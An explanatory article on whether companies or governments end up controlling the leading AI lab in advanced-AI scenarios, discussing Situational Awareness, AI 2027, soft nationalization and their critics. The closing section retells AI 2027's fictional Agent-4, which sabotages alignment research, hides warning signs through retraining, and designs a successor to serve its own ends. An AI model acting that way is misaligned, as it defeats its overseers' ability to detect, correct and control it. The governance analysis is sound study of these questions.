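# Company control or government takeover of the leading AI lab in scenarios of advanced AI

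## What does it mean for a company to keep the leading AI lab, or for a state to absorb it?

Scenarios of advanced AI are written accounts of how AI might develop over the coming years and how companies, governments and the public might respond. The leading lab is the company or project with the most capable AI systems at a given point in the story. In many scenarios, its systems get well ahead of everyone else's, and the author has to say who controls the lab. In some, a private company stays in charge under its chief executive. In others, a government, usually that of the United States, takes over by contract, forced merger or nationalization.

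Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. One such system could write a company's software, keep its books and plan its experiments. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at every intellectual task, including military planning and scientific research. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does the research that improves AI, so progress speeds up sharply. Each generation of systems helps build a better one sooner, and work that once took years might take months.

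### Why the author has to choose

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sorts possible futures for AI development into four broad trajectories. In the "Light-Touch" world, private developers carry on with little government intervention. In the "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. The other two are an international halt and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. A narrative scenario tells one possible future as a sequence of events, so it has to show particular people making decisions, which a classification can leave out. When a model starts to misbehave in testing and a rival is two months behind, somebody has to decide whether to keep training, and a chief executive with investors to answer to may decide differently from a national security adviser.

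*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), one of the best-known scenarios of this kind, compares writing a scenario to the US military's war games over Taiwan. It argues that describing the whole picture makes a writer notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss.

Who controls the leading lab also matters more the faster AI advances. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) notes that regulations take time to draft and adopt, and compares a rapid transition to a military campaign, which depends on the judgment of commanders in the field. In his view, the faster the transition, the more depends on the values and competence of the people in key positions. *AGI and World Government*, a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the extreme possibility that after a large enough intelligence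 explosion, the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. The note also lists much less dramatic outcomes, in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. In those scenarios, who runs the leading lab in any given month matters much less.

### Ownership, management and command

It helps to divide "control" of a lab, which scenarios often treat as one thing, into ownership, management and command. Ownership means holding the shares and collecting the profits. Management means running the lab day to day, including hiring, budgets and the choice of experiments. Command means having the final say over how the most capable AI is trained and used, which ultimately depends on whose orders the AI systems obey when orders conflict.

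In an ordinary company these mostly go together. Shareholders elect a board, the board appoints a chief executive, and employees do as the chief executive asks because they want to keep their jobs. An AI system has no job to lose, and if its training worked, it follows whatever chain of command its developers trained into it, which can have anyone at the top.

A state can take command of an AI lab without owning any of it. In a hypothetical company, Larkfield, the founders and a few pension funds own all the shares, and the chief executive hires the researchers, negotiates for electricity and picks the experiments. After a security scare, Larkfield agrees to train its newest model so that instructions from a panel of four federal officials override everyone else's. The chief executive later tells the model to begin work on its successor, but it waits because the panel has told it to. Officials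 now command the lab, though no shares have changed hands and the office looks the same. Conversely, a state could own 60% of Larkfield while the model still took its final orders from the chief executive.

A written chain of command does not by itself determine who has control. If nobody outside the company were watching, Larkfield's engineers might quietly retrain the model to ignore the panel. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system, and institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Officials who hear about a training run a week after it ended have authority, but they got the information too late to stop the run.

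Disputes have already arisen over who controls AI models, without any change in ownership. In mid-2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had judged ready for release. Press reports suggested that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the episode as evidence that the fight is now over who decides when a model is safe enough to release, with the company, cloud provider and government each having some claim to that authority. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) finds that governments have acted similarly with older technologies that had both civilian and military uses, asserting control over the strategic applications without taking ownership of the underlying science.

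The two branches that scenarios take therefore differ in who has final command of the leading lab. In company retention, the company's own leadership keeps final command, while in state absorption a government gains it, whether or not the government owns anything. A practical test is whose decision would stand if the chief executive and the responsible officials disagreed about what to do with the most capable system, and by that test the state has absorbed Larkfield.

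### From no oversight to full nationalization

Many arrangements lie between a lab that the state ignores and one that it owns. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), from the AI policy research group Convergence Analysis, gives the fullest catalogue. It describes thirteen sets of levers that the US government might use, each ranging from mild to drastic. Cheng and Katzke expect officials to use more of them as national security worries grow, and to resort to "total nationalization", meaning full public ownership and control, only if everything else fails. They call the gradual process soft nationalization, a term they use broadly enough to include fairly light oversight. The term is more useful in a narrower sense, in which the government gains command of a lab through contracts, orders or oversight bodies while the company stays privately owned.

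The table puts eight arrangements in rough order of growing state command.

| Arrangement | Ownership | Daily management | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special oversight | Private | Company | Company, within general law |
| Regulation | Private | Company, with duties to report or seek licences | Company, though the state can forbid certain acts |
| Defense contracts with security clearances | Private | Company, with officials vetting key staff | State directs the work it buys, company the rest |
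| Government shareholding | Partly public | Company | Depends on the votes and vetoes attached to the shares |
| Joint management committee | Private or mixed | Executives and officials together | Shared |
| Contractor consortium | Private member firms | A joint project that the firms staff | State, as sponsor, over the joint models |
| Forced pooling of computing power | Labs private, chips under state allocation | Whichever lab receives the chips | State decides who can train the largest models |
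| Full nationalization | State | State, or a contractor it hires | State |

The order is rough. A majority shareholding can give a government more control than a weak committee does, and a government can combine several arrangements or skip some.

Regulation alone can give a government varying degrees of power over a lab. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, developers had to tell the government about plans to train any model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and to disclose the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the order never required companies to run any specific test. Reporting rules like these give officials information but no authority to direct a lab. A rule that requires approval before each large training run gives them a veto, which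 lets them block a run but not make the lab build what the government wants.

Contracts can give a government influence over a company it doesn't own. Private shareholders own Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and the US government typically has no direct stake in either, but Bostrom observes that it has more say over such firms than over most other companies. It is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, posts its own staff at their plants and limits what they may share with foreigners. It can also have its orders filled first under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense. A supplier may still resist. In early 2026 Anthropic, which already had its model Claude in classified government systems, clashed with the Department of War over its refusal to support mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous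 weapons. The Cairo Review interprets the clash as a dispute over who sets the limits, since both sides agreed that the state should have the technology.

A government that buys shares in a lab becomes a part-owner immediately but doesn't always gain control. *Soft Nationalization* estimates that a minority stake of 10 to 25% gives the government "some influence". A golden share, a special class of share with a veto over major decisions, may give it more power for far less money. With more than half of the votes, the government effectively sets strategy, as the US government could at General Motors in 2009. The US government has also taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, so buying into a lab would have a recent precedent.

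With a joint management committee, officials take part directly in the lab's decisions. Cheng and Katzke cite as the precedent the War Industries Board, which coordinated American industry during the First World War. Another example is the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, a body of executives and officials that governs the fictional leading company, OpenBrain. Who commands the lab under such a committee depends on its voting rules. If each side can block the other, neither has final authority. Bostrom, replying to readers in the discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a regulated or partly absorbed private company as a "dual veto structure", in which a plan needs the approval of both company and government, whereas in a government-run project it needs only the government's. A lab under a true dual veto is between retention and absorption, and a careful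 author will say what happens when the two sides deadlock.

A consortium goes further by moving the work itself into a joint project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would eventually absorb the remaining private developers, taking the number of frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Firms that stayed outside could still train smaller models or build products on the partnership's models. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts a similar merger of the leading labs under US government leadership, which he calls The Project.

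Pooling works by controlling who gets the enormous number of specialised chips needed to train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the President might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their owners, but the effect would resemble nationalization. Whether this would be legal is contested. Pooled chips can also go to a private company, as in one ending of AI 2027, where the government centralizes computing power and combines the leading projects to give OpenBrain more resources.

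The remaining option is full nationalization, in which the state owns the lab. The state can still leave management to an outside organization, as the United States does at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, which it owns and pays a contractor to run. A state may also nationalize a lab for non-military reasons. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes that if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn them into national labs under democratic control.

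Cheng and Katzke think full nationalization is unlikely, partly because the companies involved are so large. When they wrote, Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI labs were closely integrated with the rest of the business. A reader named Akash replied that such obstacles apply to a world in which AI is a normal technology. If the government became seriously alarmed about superintelligence, he expected it to find a way around them and end up with full nationalization or something "pretty indistinguishable" from it. The response in the discussion of *Soft Nationalization* was that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, such as over cyber operations and weapons, and has much less interest in civilian uses. Both positions allow for a state that commands a lab it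 doesn't own, but they differ on how much of the lab's work the state would command. A government that came to see superintelligence itself as the security problem would have little reason to stop at military applications.

### One lab or several

Centralization means that one project, instead of several, trains the most capable models. This is a separate question from whether a company or a state controls the leading lab. Writers tend to conflate centralization with state absorption because the Manhattan Project, the usual analogy, was both centralized and run by the state.

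The only leading AI lab could be a private company. Bostrom sketches a scenario in which a publicly traded "AGI Corp" buys up its competitors while the government waives antitrust enforcement, perhaps restricts rivals' access to chips, and promises not to nationalize the winner. The company's own leadership would run the one remaining lab within the law. The government might not keep its promise, however. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be more exposed to expropriation than defense contractors are, since they could make vast profits while the public blamed them for lost jobs.

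A government can also command several labs at once, and China comes closest to this today. According to The Cairo Review, Beijing influences many private developers through model registration, security reviews, procurement, computing power and party channels, and has so far had little need to seize any of them. In a stricter version, officials would have the final say over training at every frontier lab, while the labs kept competing for customers and staff.

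Merging the labs makes it easier for the state to absorb them, but does not itself put them under state control. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) expects AGI projects to work closely with the US government however many there are. But the government's attention is limited, since there is only one President, so fewer projects would mean closer integration with each. Scenario writers can also vary the number of labs independently of state control. For example, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a follow-up to *AI 2027*, replaces the single dominant company with several competing ones.

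## How does Situational Awareness argue that the government will take over?

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, after working on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Its fourth chapter, "The Project", is probably the best-known forecast of a government takeover of AI labs. The chapter's main claim is that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whichever administration is in office. Aschenbrenner also thinks the government should have one, and calls it the only sane option, but he expects it to happen whether or not anyone likes it.

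The forecast combines state absorption with centralization, and some of Aschenbrenner's arguments establish less than either.

### The path to The Project

Situational Awareness starts with AI's commercial success. Aschenbrenner expected that by 2025 or 2026, AI would bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, he expected AI agents trained on computing clusters worth over $100 billion to be automating software engineering and other office work. Each advance would persuade more people that AGI was close, until leading scientists, executives and officials agreed. He bases this on the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb might be possible, and colleagues dismissed the idea, but the government acted once most scientists were convinced.

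Aschenbrenner expects shocks to speed up the government's change of mind. The first terrifying demonstration of AI might be a model that helps novices make biological weapons, or one that hacks critical systems by itself. Americans might also discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs. He thinks such a discovery is fairly likely to be a major part of the final trigger, because every senator and security official would then have a strong opinion about how the labs protect their secrets.

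In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington will turn somber and officials will start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The labs then agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge. Aschenbrenner puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks and compares the merger to the safety commitments that AI labs made to the White House in 2023. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. The intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have so far been much more accurate than his political ones.

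Most of these steps are changes in what people believe. The chapter has no scene in which a lab refuses to merge and the government has to force it to.

Congress gets involved partly because of the cost. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released on the same day as the essays, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected the largest training cluster to need about 1 gigawatt of power in 2026 and 10 gigawatts in 2028. By 2030 it would need 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of US electricity production, and cost a trillion dollars. When Patel pointed out that Microsoft can issue bonds, Aschenbrenner conceded that private money could build the trillion-dollar cluster, but said that it would be tough and that building it quickly would require the government. This is a reason for subsidies and fast permits, which a government can provide without taking control of anything.

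### What form he expects

Aschenbrenner thinks the government could literally nationalize the labs and put researchers on the military's payroll, but he expects something smoother. The government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The large cloud companies, the AI labs and the government would form a joint venture through defense contracts or something similar, and it would in practice be a national security project. A footnote adds that this would be an unusually large private role in a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies make components for nuclear weapons but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

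In conversation with Patel, his other comparisons included Skunk Works, the Lockheed Martin division known for secret military aircraft, and Operation Warp Speed, the US program that placed large advance orders for Covid vaccines. These imply different degrees of government control. A division like Skunk Works builds what its military customer specifies, in secret. If the government had that much say over the most capable AI in the world, it would have absorbed the lab. Under Warp Speed, the drug companies ran their own research and the government was a very large customer, so a similar program for AI could leave company executives in command.

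Aschenbrenner's most cautious claim to Patel was that intelligence agencies would have to run the labs' security. Patel said he could accept something close to that, with several companies still competing, the government helping with security, and each company having to talk to the national security adviser before launching its next big training cluster. Aschenbrenner asked in reply whether a chief executive would be the one to launch a cyberattack on Chinese data centers. That is a fair question about who uses the systems, but it doesn't settle who should train them. Because the forecast covers everything from government-run security to a single merged lab, it has a good chance of coming true in some form but gives little indication of who would be in command.

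Aschenbrenner says Congress would have to approve the trillions of dollars in spending, and he also wants it involved as a check. Congress and even the Vice President didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and he thinks the country shouldn't repeat that secrecy. He suggests that the Senate should confirm The Project's key officials.

Aschenbrenner expects the companies to return to civilian business after the dangerous period, much as Boeing used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. Patel asked whom they would sell to if the project already had robot factories and needed nothing from the rest of society. Aschenbrenner said he didn't know and that it would be rough.

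### What he leaves open

Aschenbrenner takes it as settled that the government will step in, but leaves open when. He would like it to do so early, because officials need a couple of years to secure the labs, learn the subject and get a merged lab working. If they wait until the intelligence explosion has begun, spies will already have the secrets. Patel objected that nationalization is hard to reverse, so the government should wait until it knows how fast AI is progressing. Aschenbrenner replied that nobody will nationalize anything while the situation is unclear, and that the government is much more likely to act too late than too early.

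He also leaves the choice of allies open. He envisions a close group of democracies under something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would bring parts of the chip supply chain. A wider group of countries, including some that aren't democracies, would get the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Allies would act as a check on Washington, but their involvement would make secrets somewhat harder to keep. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* rates an allied project as less secure than a national one but more secure than a corporate one.

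Aschenbrenner considers competence perhaps the most important unknown. Patel doubted that merging the labs would speed anything up, since each has its own research process and somebody would have to choose between rival designs for the next big run. Aschenbrenner pointed to Google's merger of its Brain and DeepMind teams, which was somewhat messy but produced good results. Patel replied that those teams belonged to one company and merged at a much earlier stage. On checks and balances, Aschenbrenner holds that democratic institutions are a safer chain of command than a chief executive, but he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how that chain would look inside The Project.

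### The Covid analogy

Aschenbrenner uses the Covid pandemic as evidence that Washington can change course this quickly. He recalls that in late February 2020, infections were plainly growing exponentially, but almost nobody took it seriously, and the mayor of New York was encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10% of GDP. He expects the response to AI to be just as late, crude and large.

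The Covid response is good evidence that Washington's calm today is a poor guide to what it will do after a shock, but much weaker evidence for a takeover. Governments closed businesses, sent out money and ordered vaccines, but they left the drug companies under their own management. Patel thought Warp Speed was the only part of the response that worked, and private companies had led it. Aschenbrenner replied that the government's advance orders had mattered too, and that The Project would look more like Warp Speed than Patel supposed. That makes the analogy fit better, but it also moves the forecast closer to one in which companies keep control.

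AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna was more pessimistic in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). Institutions had already dealt with SARS, but the lessons they learned applied poorly to the new coronavirus, partly because people without symptoms could spread it. AGI may likewise differ from weaker AI systems in ways that make officials' experience with those systems less useful.

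Aschenbrenner can accept most of this, since he predicts a clumsy response himself. But a late response may do more harm with AI than with Covid. A government that wasted February 2020 could still order vaccines in May. One that starts to act halfway through an intelligence explosion may find that a rival has stolen the most capable model and that its own officials don't understand what the lab's systems are doing. The warning signs are also easier to miss, because a lab can keep a jump in capability secret, while anyone can see hospitals filling up.

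### Military importance

Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence will probably have made the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. The US would first have to defend against superhuman hackers, engineered pathogens and swarms of stealthy drones that might destroy its nuclear forces before they could be used. He concludes that AGI has to be a defense project, whether or not it is formally private, and will require extremely close cooperation with the national security state.

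Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts that investment will grow as fast as Aschenbrenner says, that this will produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential in military competition. He denies that a government takeover follows. Electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet are all essential to modern armed forces, yet the government is a customer for each, and often not the largest. It can leave most of the supply chain open because it only has to guard the last few steps. A country with plenty of electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the right engineers. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since the state directly oversees most of the process.

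Tabarrok thinks it matters whether AGI is more like a bomb or a power supply. If it is a single machine that carries out any order, governments will fight for exclusive control of it. But if it is a raw input that thousands of users combine with their own tools and information, the armed forces can buy it like anyone else and keep only their own applications secret. He finds support for the second view in *Situational Awareness*, where Aschenbrenner stresses how much a model gains from "unhobbling", meaning the tools, training and context that turn it into a useful worker. On SWE-Bench, a test of real software engineering problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% alone and 14 to 23% inside Devin, a coding agent built around it.

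Aschenbrenner could answer that an AGI able to do a skilled engineer's job, unlike electricity, could help design a bomber and work out many of the secret last steps itself. He expects AGI to arrive as a drop-in remote worker that needs very little integration. Almost all the value would then be in the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a spy can copy. The SWE-Bench scores date from 2024, and developers have since trained much of that ability into the models themselves, which supports Aschenbrenner's view.

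However, one of Aschenbrenner's own historical examples supports Tabarrok. He notes that the most expensive defense research project of the Second World War was the B-29 bomber, which cost more than the Manhattan Project. Boeing built it and stayed a private company. The government had a great deal of influence over bombers because they were so important to the military, but it did not gain final control of Boeing.

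### Espionage

Aschenbrenner argues that China will steal both the model weights and the research ideas behind them if the labs carry on as they are. In his view, no company could withstand the full effort of a major intelligence service by itself. Adequate protection would require harsh vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed government-approved rooms, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical defense of the data centers. He comes close to saying that the need for such security alone makes the government project necessary.

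Security specialists share much of the diagnosis in *Situational Awareness*. The 2024 post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most labs at security level 2 or 3, on a scale where level 5 is needed to defend against the most capable states. Reaching level 5 might take five years of research and development, and companies had little commercial reason to pay for it. But the post favors a partnership between government and industry. Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, likewise calls for a national sprint to secure American AI, which a government can run without taking control of the companies.

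Forethought likewise argues that the government could provide strong security to several labs without merging them, or require the labs to provide it themselves. The companies would have reason to comply because they have so much money at stake. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more resources to defend them with, but it would also be a more tempting target, so spies might go after it earlier and try harder. If it grew large enough, it might even have more people and buildings to protect than the separate labs combined.

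Aschenbrenner's espionage argument strongly supports a government presence inside the labs, but gives weaker support for merging them or giving the state final command. It gives some support for merging because several labs are only as secure as the worst-guarded one. Agencies that decide who may enter the building, see the weights or quit would also have a strong hold over the company, but they could do that job without choosing the next training run.

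### Safety under competition

Aschenbrenner comes closer to arguing for government command itself when he says that the labs are startups under commercial pressure, and that competition could push all of them to rush through the intelligence explosion. At some point the United States may want to use part of its lead to make the systems safe, which no company can do by itself if its rivals keep going. He thinks regulation suits slower times, because an agency that needs years to write a standard can't keep up with a situation that changes every week.

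Situational Awareness describes a moment when tests of the newest model give ambiguous results and nobody is sure whether the next generation will stay under control. A three-month delay would help, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and begun an intelligence explosion. Whoever decides whether to delay needs the secret intelligence, the technical results and the authority to stop work at every American lab, and a chief executive would have at most two of these.

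This is the chapter's best argument for state command, though officials could impose the three-month delay on all the labs at once with only a veto over large training runs. A veto would not let them order a lab to drop its products and put its best people on safety work, which Aschenbrenner might well want in that situation.

It is also unclear whether The Project would build AI more carefully than separate labs would. Merging the labs would end most of the racing between them, but Forethought suspects that it would prompt China to speed up. If Congress had funded the project to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment would also be politically harder, even with a comfortable lead.

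Officials who see secret intelligence can still misjudge a race. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious. They had even accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. She also cites the panic that followed the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, though later analysis suggested that existing trends could have predicted its performance. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would handle decisions about safety in a race well, only that leaving them to startups is closer to "praying for the best".

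### International stability

Only a state can do some of the jobs on Aschenbrenner's list. The government would defend data centers against sabotage or attack, bring allies together, and build and enforce a nonproliferation regime that keeps hostile states and terrorists from using superintelligence to make new weapons. He also wants it to win the race against authoritarian powers by enough to leave time for caution. But a government can conduct diplomacy, provide air defense and enforce treaties without commanding a lab. He himself mentions that the United States helped set up a nonproliferation regime for nuclear technology while private companies built civilian reactors.

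Corin Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, attack the race that The Project is supposed to win. They take over the two assumptions behind it, that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might prefer to attack data centers and chip factories, with hackers or conventional weapons, before the project was finished. The United States could avoid that danger in three ways:

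- China doesn't understand what superintelligence means, which contradicts the second assumption.
- The project stays secret, which is hardly possible at the scale it needs.
- China thinks it can win, in which case the race is close and an American victory is far from certain.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome and each races only if it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, an agreement that inspectors can verify would be worth more than a head start.

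Aschenbrenner partly answers this by offering to share the benefits with countries that give up their own projects. He could add that a private lab on the verge of superintelligence would frighten Beijing just as much and would lack the authority to sign a treaty. Sarah Kreps gives some support for haste in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), where she argues that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can easily misread each other. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that racing already leads developers to cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or war.

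### Does the forecast help to cause the race?

International relations scholars call it securitization when political actors present an issue as a threat to survival and so win acceptance for measures that ordinary politics would rule out. The measures that follow depend on whose survival is supposed to be at stake. Governments have a reason to hold superintelligence back together if it endangers humanity, but to build it faster and in secret if the danger is that China gets it first. Aschenbrenner worries about both dangers, but The Project is mainly a response to the second.

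Aschenbrenner's critics charge that by calling this outcome inevitable he makes it more likely. A critique in Lawfare calls it dangerous to sell false existential stakes to national security officials. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the essays as part of a longer campaign by technology companies and investors, and warns that the story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. It also disputes the essays' claims about China. The country's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the government had made no concerted move to centralize computing power. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which is roughly Tabarrok's view. Transformer adds that Aschenbrenner had a financial interest. Soon after publication, he launched a hedge fund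 that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

Aschenbrenner's hedge fund doesn't make his forecast wrong. The charge that the forecast is self-fulfilling is harder for him to answer, because his path to The Project depends on what scientists and officials come to believe. He told Patel that researchers who would refuse to join today might change their minds once somebody explained how much their work mattered to the free world. In November 2024, five months after the essays appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The timing shows how quickly the idea became respectable, though it doesn't prove that he influenced the recommendation.

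Aschenbrenner's best reply is that any government would step in, whatever it had read beforehand, if a company announced that it had a billion superhuman scientists who could hack anything. Patel heard a similar intuition in Washington, where people working on AI policy first told him that nationalization was very hard, then conceded that the government would probably nationalize superintelligence anyway. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes the AI race, also treats closer state involvement and consolidation as results of geopolitical competition. On that view, Aschenbrenner only predicted what rivalry would have produced without him, and his early warning might at least give officials time to design the takeover properly.

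The idea of an AI race has also spread without leading to The Project. According to Foreign Affairs, the Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan, "Winning the AI Race", treated AI as a contest with a single winner. Yet according to Transformer, the plan aimed to remove regulatory barriers and spread American technology abroad, and companies cited China as a reason to leave them alone. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. The Project requires officials to believe in superintelligence as well as the race, and a government that believes only in the race may leave it to the companies. Aschenbrenner would presumably say that such officials don't yet see what is coming, just as the mayor of New York didn't with Covid in early March 2020.

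## How does control move from the CEO to a joint committee in AI 2027?

AI 2027 tells a story similar to Aschenbrenner's forecast, but month by month, so readers can see who holds which power at each point. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. In their story, the US government signs a contract with OpenBrain, the fictional leading lab, and keeps expanding it, but never seizes the company. OpenBrain's American competitors start three to nine months behind. From mid-2026, Beijing gathers China's best AI researchers around DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival.

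### A contract that keeps growing

The Department of Defense starts buying more from OpenBrain in late 2026, for hacking, data analysis and research. In February 2027 the company shows officials Agent-2, a model that hacks almost as well as the best humans and can run in thousands of copies. OpenBrain volunteers the briefing because the executive branch is almost the only body that could still stop it, and might find out anyway. AI moves from fifth to second place among the administration's priorities. Somebody suggests nationalizing the company, and a staffer drafts a memo for the President with options from business as usual to full nationalization. His advisers, who are tech industry leaders, tell him that nationalization would destroy what makes the company valuable, so he only adds security requirements to the contract.

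OpenBrain's new security measures come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing Agent-2's weights. The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. In May, the contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees do, but some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathizers lose their roles or their jobs, the last group because they might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain can spare them because AI already does so much of the work. The clearance requirement gives officials a say over who works at the lab and removes several of the people most likely to object to its plans.

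By August, AI has sped up OpenBrain's research about 25 times, and the mood among the officials who know about it is as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War. The White House orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further and wiretaps the company's employees. These measures catch the last Chinese spy. The White House also draws up contingency plans in case America's lead shrinks. Under one, the government would use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. Under another, the Pentagon would attack Chinese data centers. A much smaller group plans for an AI that escapes human control, and diplomats consider what an arms control treaty might look like.

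OpenBrain benefits from the first of these plans, which harms its American rivals. In July, those rivals had pushed for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they failed because OpenBrain had the President's support. OpenBrain's CEO still decides what the company trains next. Officials can vet his staff and tap their phones, but they have made almost no requests about the models themselves, apart from an emergency shutdown system that both sides agree to install.

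### The leak

The crisis starts in September with Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and runs as 300,000 copies. OpenBrain trains its models to follow the Spec, a written document of goals, rules and principles. This training has failed with Agent-4, which is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work on making AI follow the Spec. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor, Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

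So far this is the company's decision. Then in October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the New York Times, despite firings in May that were meant to prevent leaks. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and researchers. Allied governments, which had seen only obsolete models, demand a pause. The White House worries about misaligned AI, about jobs, and about a very powerful private company whose goals may differ from the country's.

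The White House responds by expanding OpenBrain's contract again to set up an Oversight Committee made up of company leaders and several government employees. It considers replacing the CEO with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense protests from employees. It tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control and now has the oversight it needed.

It is odd that the White House gives in to the employees' protests. In AI 2027, most of OpenBrain's human staff could no longer contribute usefully by June, though removing all the staff would still have halved the pace of research. By September they could barely follow what the AIs were doing, so the employees who threaten to walk out in October do work that matters less every week. A better explanation, which the story doesn't give, is that OpenBrain has only about ten experienced researchers working on how to align systems this capable.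 If they left, hardly anyone could check Agent-4, and the White House would have to explain that to Congress. It is also unclear how the White House could have removed the CEO, since a customer can threaten to cancel a contract but doesn't normally appoint its supplier's management.

### Six votes to four

The worried researchers ask the new committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it, and that AI could take over. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which the company adds some safety training and better monitoring but continues at almost full speed.

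AI 2027 splits into two endings at the committee's vote. In the race ending, the members vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, they vote 6–4 to slow down and reassess, so the two results differ by only two members' votes.

AI 2027 doesn't say how the ten seats are divided between company and government, or who votes which way, so it is unclear whether the government has taken over OpenBrain by this point. Six officials could overrule the chief executive whenever they agreed among themselves, but if there were only three, he could outvote them with his colleagues' support. The vote does show that a majority is enough, so neither side has a veto, and that the chief executive can no longer settle the matter alone.

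The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the same vote and wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control. In the race ending, the committee's first big decision largely follows the chief executive's compromise.

### The race ending

OpenBrain changes the Spec a little and retrains Agent-4 until the warning signs go away, but the underlying problem remains. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027.

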